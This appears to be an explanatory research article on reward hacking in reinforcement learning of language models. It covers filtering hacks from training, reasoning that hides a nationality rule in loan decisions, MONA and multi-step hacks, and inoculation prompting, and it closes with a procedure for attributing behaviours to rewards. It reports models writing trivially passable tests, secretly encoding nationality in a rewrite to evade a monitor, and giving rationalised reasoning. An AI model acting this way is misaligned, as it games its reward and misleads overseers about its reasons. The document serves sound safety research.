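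Readers of the post objected that the dataset is small, that the judge could have missed hacks, and that the result would be unsurprising if most of the reasoning openly discussed cheating. Azarbal found two or three missed hacks by hand and removed them. Of ten random samples, Azarbal labeled two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. Another reader pointed out that training and testing still differed, because the filter removed every hack from training but not from testing. The most useful follow-up would be to train on the answers without the reasoning. If the reasoning causes the increase in hacking, the increase should mostly disappear. Azarbal and colleagues saw the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack.

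In ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for hacks, thoughts that lead to hacking would lower the reward and get negative credit. But accurate labels don't guarantee a good result there either. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), hacking emerged in four of ten runs, although the trainer removed every labeled hack from the update. The label covered only responses that overwrote the tests and lacked a full correct solution. Responses that overwrote the tests and also solved the problem stayed in, and training made them more common, but a search of the remaining episodes for labeled hacks would have found none. Removing a hack also gives it zero credit, whereas a penalty would have discouraged it.

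### Loan decisions and leftover reasoning

In *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), Arditi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to judge loan applications. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American one. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

The model never cited nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses after training, compared with 42.8% before, usually while restating the application. But its reasoning changed with the applicant's nationality. It described a $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern for a Canadian applicant and as a sign of high risk for an otherwise identical American applicant.

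A blog post, *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), argues that much of what models write in their chains of thought is a leftover from training that they no longer use. To test this, Arditi made the trained model give its recommendation immediately:

| Condition | Recommendations that followed the rule (%) |
|---|---|
| With reasoning | 99.5 |
| Immediate answer, original system prompt | 73.6 |
| Immediate answer, system prompt that asks only for a recommendation | 81.3 |

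The post concludes that the model can usually do the work without its reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. This reading is generous because guessing would score 50%. A model that knew the answer for 47% of applications and guessed the rest would score 73.6%, and one that knew it for 63% would score 81.3%.

Another test by Arditi and colleagues suggests the opposite. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning, and had the model recommend again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the answer mostly followed the reasoning. That share fell to 75% when the model could add more reasoning before answering, and to 37% when it was given only the first half of the old reasoning and wrote the rest itself.

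Readers disagreed about what the 85% means. One argued that the model decides from the nationality at the start, writes reasons to match, and then bases its verdict on those reasons because that is easier than finding one word in the prompt. On this view, the verdict's dependence on the reasoning would fade with longer or more varied training. Another noted that the reasoning often ends with something close to a verdict, such as that the applicant will probably repay on time, so keeping the reasoning should nearly always determine the answer.

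The two tests are compatible if nationality can affect the answer both directly and through the reasoning. When the two conflict, the answer usually follows the reasoning, and when there is no reasoning, the direct route still produces part of the effect. Either test alone would mislead a developer.

### Correlation and cause

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* also claims more broadly that training reinforces reasoning because it correlates with reward, whether or not it causes the right answer. The evidence comes from loan experiments with other rules, in which Arditi and colleagues measured before training whether the model was right more often when it cited the relevant attribute as a reason. Training tended to make these citations more common under rules where they went with more right answers, and less common where they went with more wrong ones. For example, when the rule was to approve applicants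 who spent more than they earned, a model that cited income would usually draw the sensible conclusion and be wrong.

These correlations don't distinguish between the two explanations. The model writes its reasoning before its answer, so citing income probably caused the wrong answers. Because the policy samples each token at random, training neither reinforces nor discourages text that merely accompanies success, on average, although noise or spillover can still make it more common.

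Leftover reasoning can occur even when credit is assigned correctly. Suppose that, early in training, the model calls a shortfall minor half the time and then approves 90% of those applications. The other half of the time, it calls the shortfall serious and approves 20%. Later, it learns to read the nationality directly when it answers.

| Stage and applicant | Approval after "minor" (%) | Approval after "serious" (%) | Advantage of "minor" |
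|---|---|---|---|
| Early, Canadian | 90 | 20 | +0.35 |
| Early, American | 90 | 20 | −0.35 |
| Late, Canadian | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Late, American | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Early in training, the wording affects the answer, so accurate credit ties the wording to nationality. Later the wording has no effect, but the outcome reward doesn't train the policy to drop it. Text can therefore be useful when training reinforces it and have no effect later, and testing only the final model can't reveal this. The numbers are invented, and Arditi and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the wording at earlier checkpoints.

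One reader objected that idle reasoning would mostly disappear under a strong length penalty, as long as the reward otherwise depended only on the outcome and the test inputs resembled the training ones. The post's author agreed that it probably would. If the penalty subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every token, 300 idle tokens lower the reward by 0.3, so their advantage is negative instead of zero. The author still advises against such a penalty, because it could push the model to hide its reasoning in fewer words and, in the loan task, might end the reasoning altogether. The objection limits the hypothesis to rewards that don't penalize length, but nobody in the discussion had tested the objection. More generally, penalizing one part of an output can also change the reasoning text, which makes that text weaker evidence of what the reward reinforced.

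### Keeping later rewards from earlier steps

Changing which rewards count toward a step's credit is a more direct way to find out what reinforced that step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, does this to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward later. In MONA's basic form, a step's credit includes only its own reward, as if γ were 0. To encourage useful preparation, an overseer can add a reward for steps that look likely to help later, but this approval must not depend on what happens afterwards.

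In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which those tests graded. The test-writing step earned a reward for valid and correct tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited this step with the code's reward, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA runs used the same rewards but did not credit the test-writing step with the code's reward. Their measured reward was lower, but their code did better on the good tests.

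The two kinds of run differed only in how far back a reward could reinforce actions. With ten runs of each, the comparison is strong evidence that the later reward reinforced the trivial tests, whereas reading the rewarded episodes could only have suggested it.

In a two-step version of the loan task, the model rewrote each application without the nationality and then decided from the rewrite alone. Nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's hardly changed. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite.

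The hacking came back when Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the task and used the result as the approval. VinePPO uses similar resampling to estimate value. If the reward is wrong, such estimates accurately credit early steps for helping to exploit it.

MONA can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, and the policy won't learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems.

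An accident in the same project shows why it is worth removing a suspected reward before attributing a behavior to it. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite, and this penalty seemed to have taught the model to hide nationality. *MONA three month later* (2025) reports that one run rewarded such mentions because of a sign error, yet produced almost the same results. The team suspects that earlier safety training had already made the model avoid the subject. If so, neither the penalty nor the reward had much effect, because training can't reinforce an action that the policy almost never samples.

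### The same hack under different prompts

Credit applies to an action in its context, so what a model learns from a rewarded hack also depends on the training prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking, tested a prompt that told the model to exploit a loophole during reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the instruction, the hacking nearly disappeared. Performance on the real task fell early in training with this prompt and recovered only partly, whereas it recovered and kept improving when the researchers penalized detected hacks.

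This technique, *inoculation prompting*, also works in supervised training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes choosing the instruction that most strongly elicits the unwanted behavior. That fits the policy gradient, since reinforcing an action that the prompt has already made nearly certain barely changes the policy.

The behavior may still appear under other prompts. Another 2025 paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that called them malicious and evil. They behaved normally under default prompts but misbehaved more broadly when told they were evil. Even a prompt that told them they write secure code brought back some of the misbehavior.

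The experiment with honest solutions was the reverse case, because the prompt that explained the behavior was missing during training. The creature metaphors also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. This may be because the prompt asked for playfulness but never for goblins, though that is a guess.

### A procedure for finished runs

These steps go from the easiest evidence to the most demanding. A developer can stop early, provided that the claim stops there too.

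1. *Compare rates within prompts.* Count the behavior in high-reward and low-reward responses to the same prompt. If it comes late in an episode, compare only episodes that had reached the same state, or the redundant search will look useful again.
2. *Compare checkpoints.* Sample from the model before, during and after the run on a fixed set of prompts, including some from outside the rewarded condition. The checkpoints should differ only by the reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found that training on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can raise or lower a model's own rate of hacking.
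3. *Ablate the reward component.* Restart from the same checkpoint without the suspected reward and leave the data alone. Several runs are necessary. If a behavior appears in 40% of runs, three runs will all miss it 22% of the time.
4. *Remove the behavior and measure again.* If the grader reads the text directly, edit the response and regrade it. If the behavior works through later actions, replace it and let the policy continue from the restored state. Use the checkpoint that wrote the episode to find out what the behavior contributed then, and the final checkpoint to find out whether the model still needs it. The same test works for a cue in the prompt. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a model trained on mathematics problems with the answers leaked as hints failed once the researchers removed or replaced the hints.
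5. *State the claim no more strongly than the test allows.*

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The behavior occurs in rewarded episodes | The policy sometimes did this and still earned the reward |
| It is more common in high-reward responses to the same prompt | The reward favored the behavior or something that accompanies it |
| It is more common in later checkpoints | The training between those checkpoints made it more common |
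| It no longer rises without one reward component | That component contributed to the rise in this setup |
| Replacing it lowers the reward at the checkpoint that wrote it | It helped to earn the reward at that stage |
| Replacing it changes nothing at the final checkpoint | The final model doesn't need it on these prompts, though an earlier one may have |

OpenAI's evidence on creature metaphors reaches the third row. It supports the claim that the Nerdy reward favored responses with creature words and that these words became more common during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. To show that the reward caused the spread, OpenAI would need a run that removed the reward and left the data unfiltered.
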